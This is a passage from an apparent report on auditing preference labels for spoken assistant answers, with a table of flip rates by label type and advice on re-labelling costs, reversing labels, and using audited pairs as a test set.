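| A factual error in one answer | 40,000 | 10% (5–18%) | 0.80 | Keep |
| More detail | 35,000 | 55% (44–65%) | −0.09 | Re-label some, drop the rest |
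| Better link to the earlier turn | 15,000 | 38% (28–48%) | 0.25 | Re-label |
| Tables and headings | 10,000 | 50% (40–60%) | 0.00 | Drop |

The flip rate for the whole dataset is 34%, which describes none of the groups well. A developer who knew only that figure might discard 40,000 good labels about facts, or train on 35,000 labels about detail that carry almost no information about listeners' preferences.

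Having nine listeners re-label a pair costs about $4 in total, so re-labelling every pair in the group about detail would cost roughly $143,000. The developer may only be able to afford a few thousand pairs, or fewer listeners for each. Dropping the pairs about tables and headings loses little, because a listener can't hear either.

When the flip rate is above one half, reversing the labels is reasonable only if a larger sample confirms the rate and the listeners' reasons explain it. The interval for the detail group includes 50%, so the reversed labels could easily be no better than the originals. Broukhim and colleagues' 68% flip rate for prompts that depended on an earlier turn comes from only 40 prompts, and its interval runs from about 52% to 80%.

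For labels about facts or safety, the developer should check the content of each reversed pair and keep the text label if it is right, because listeners may have missed an error.

If the developer keeps the audited pairs out of the training data, the developer can also use them after training as a test set with native labels.
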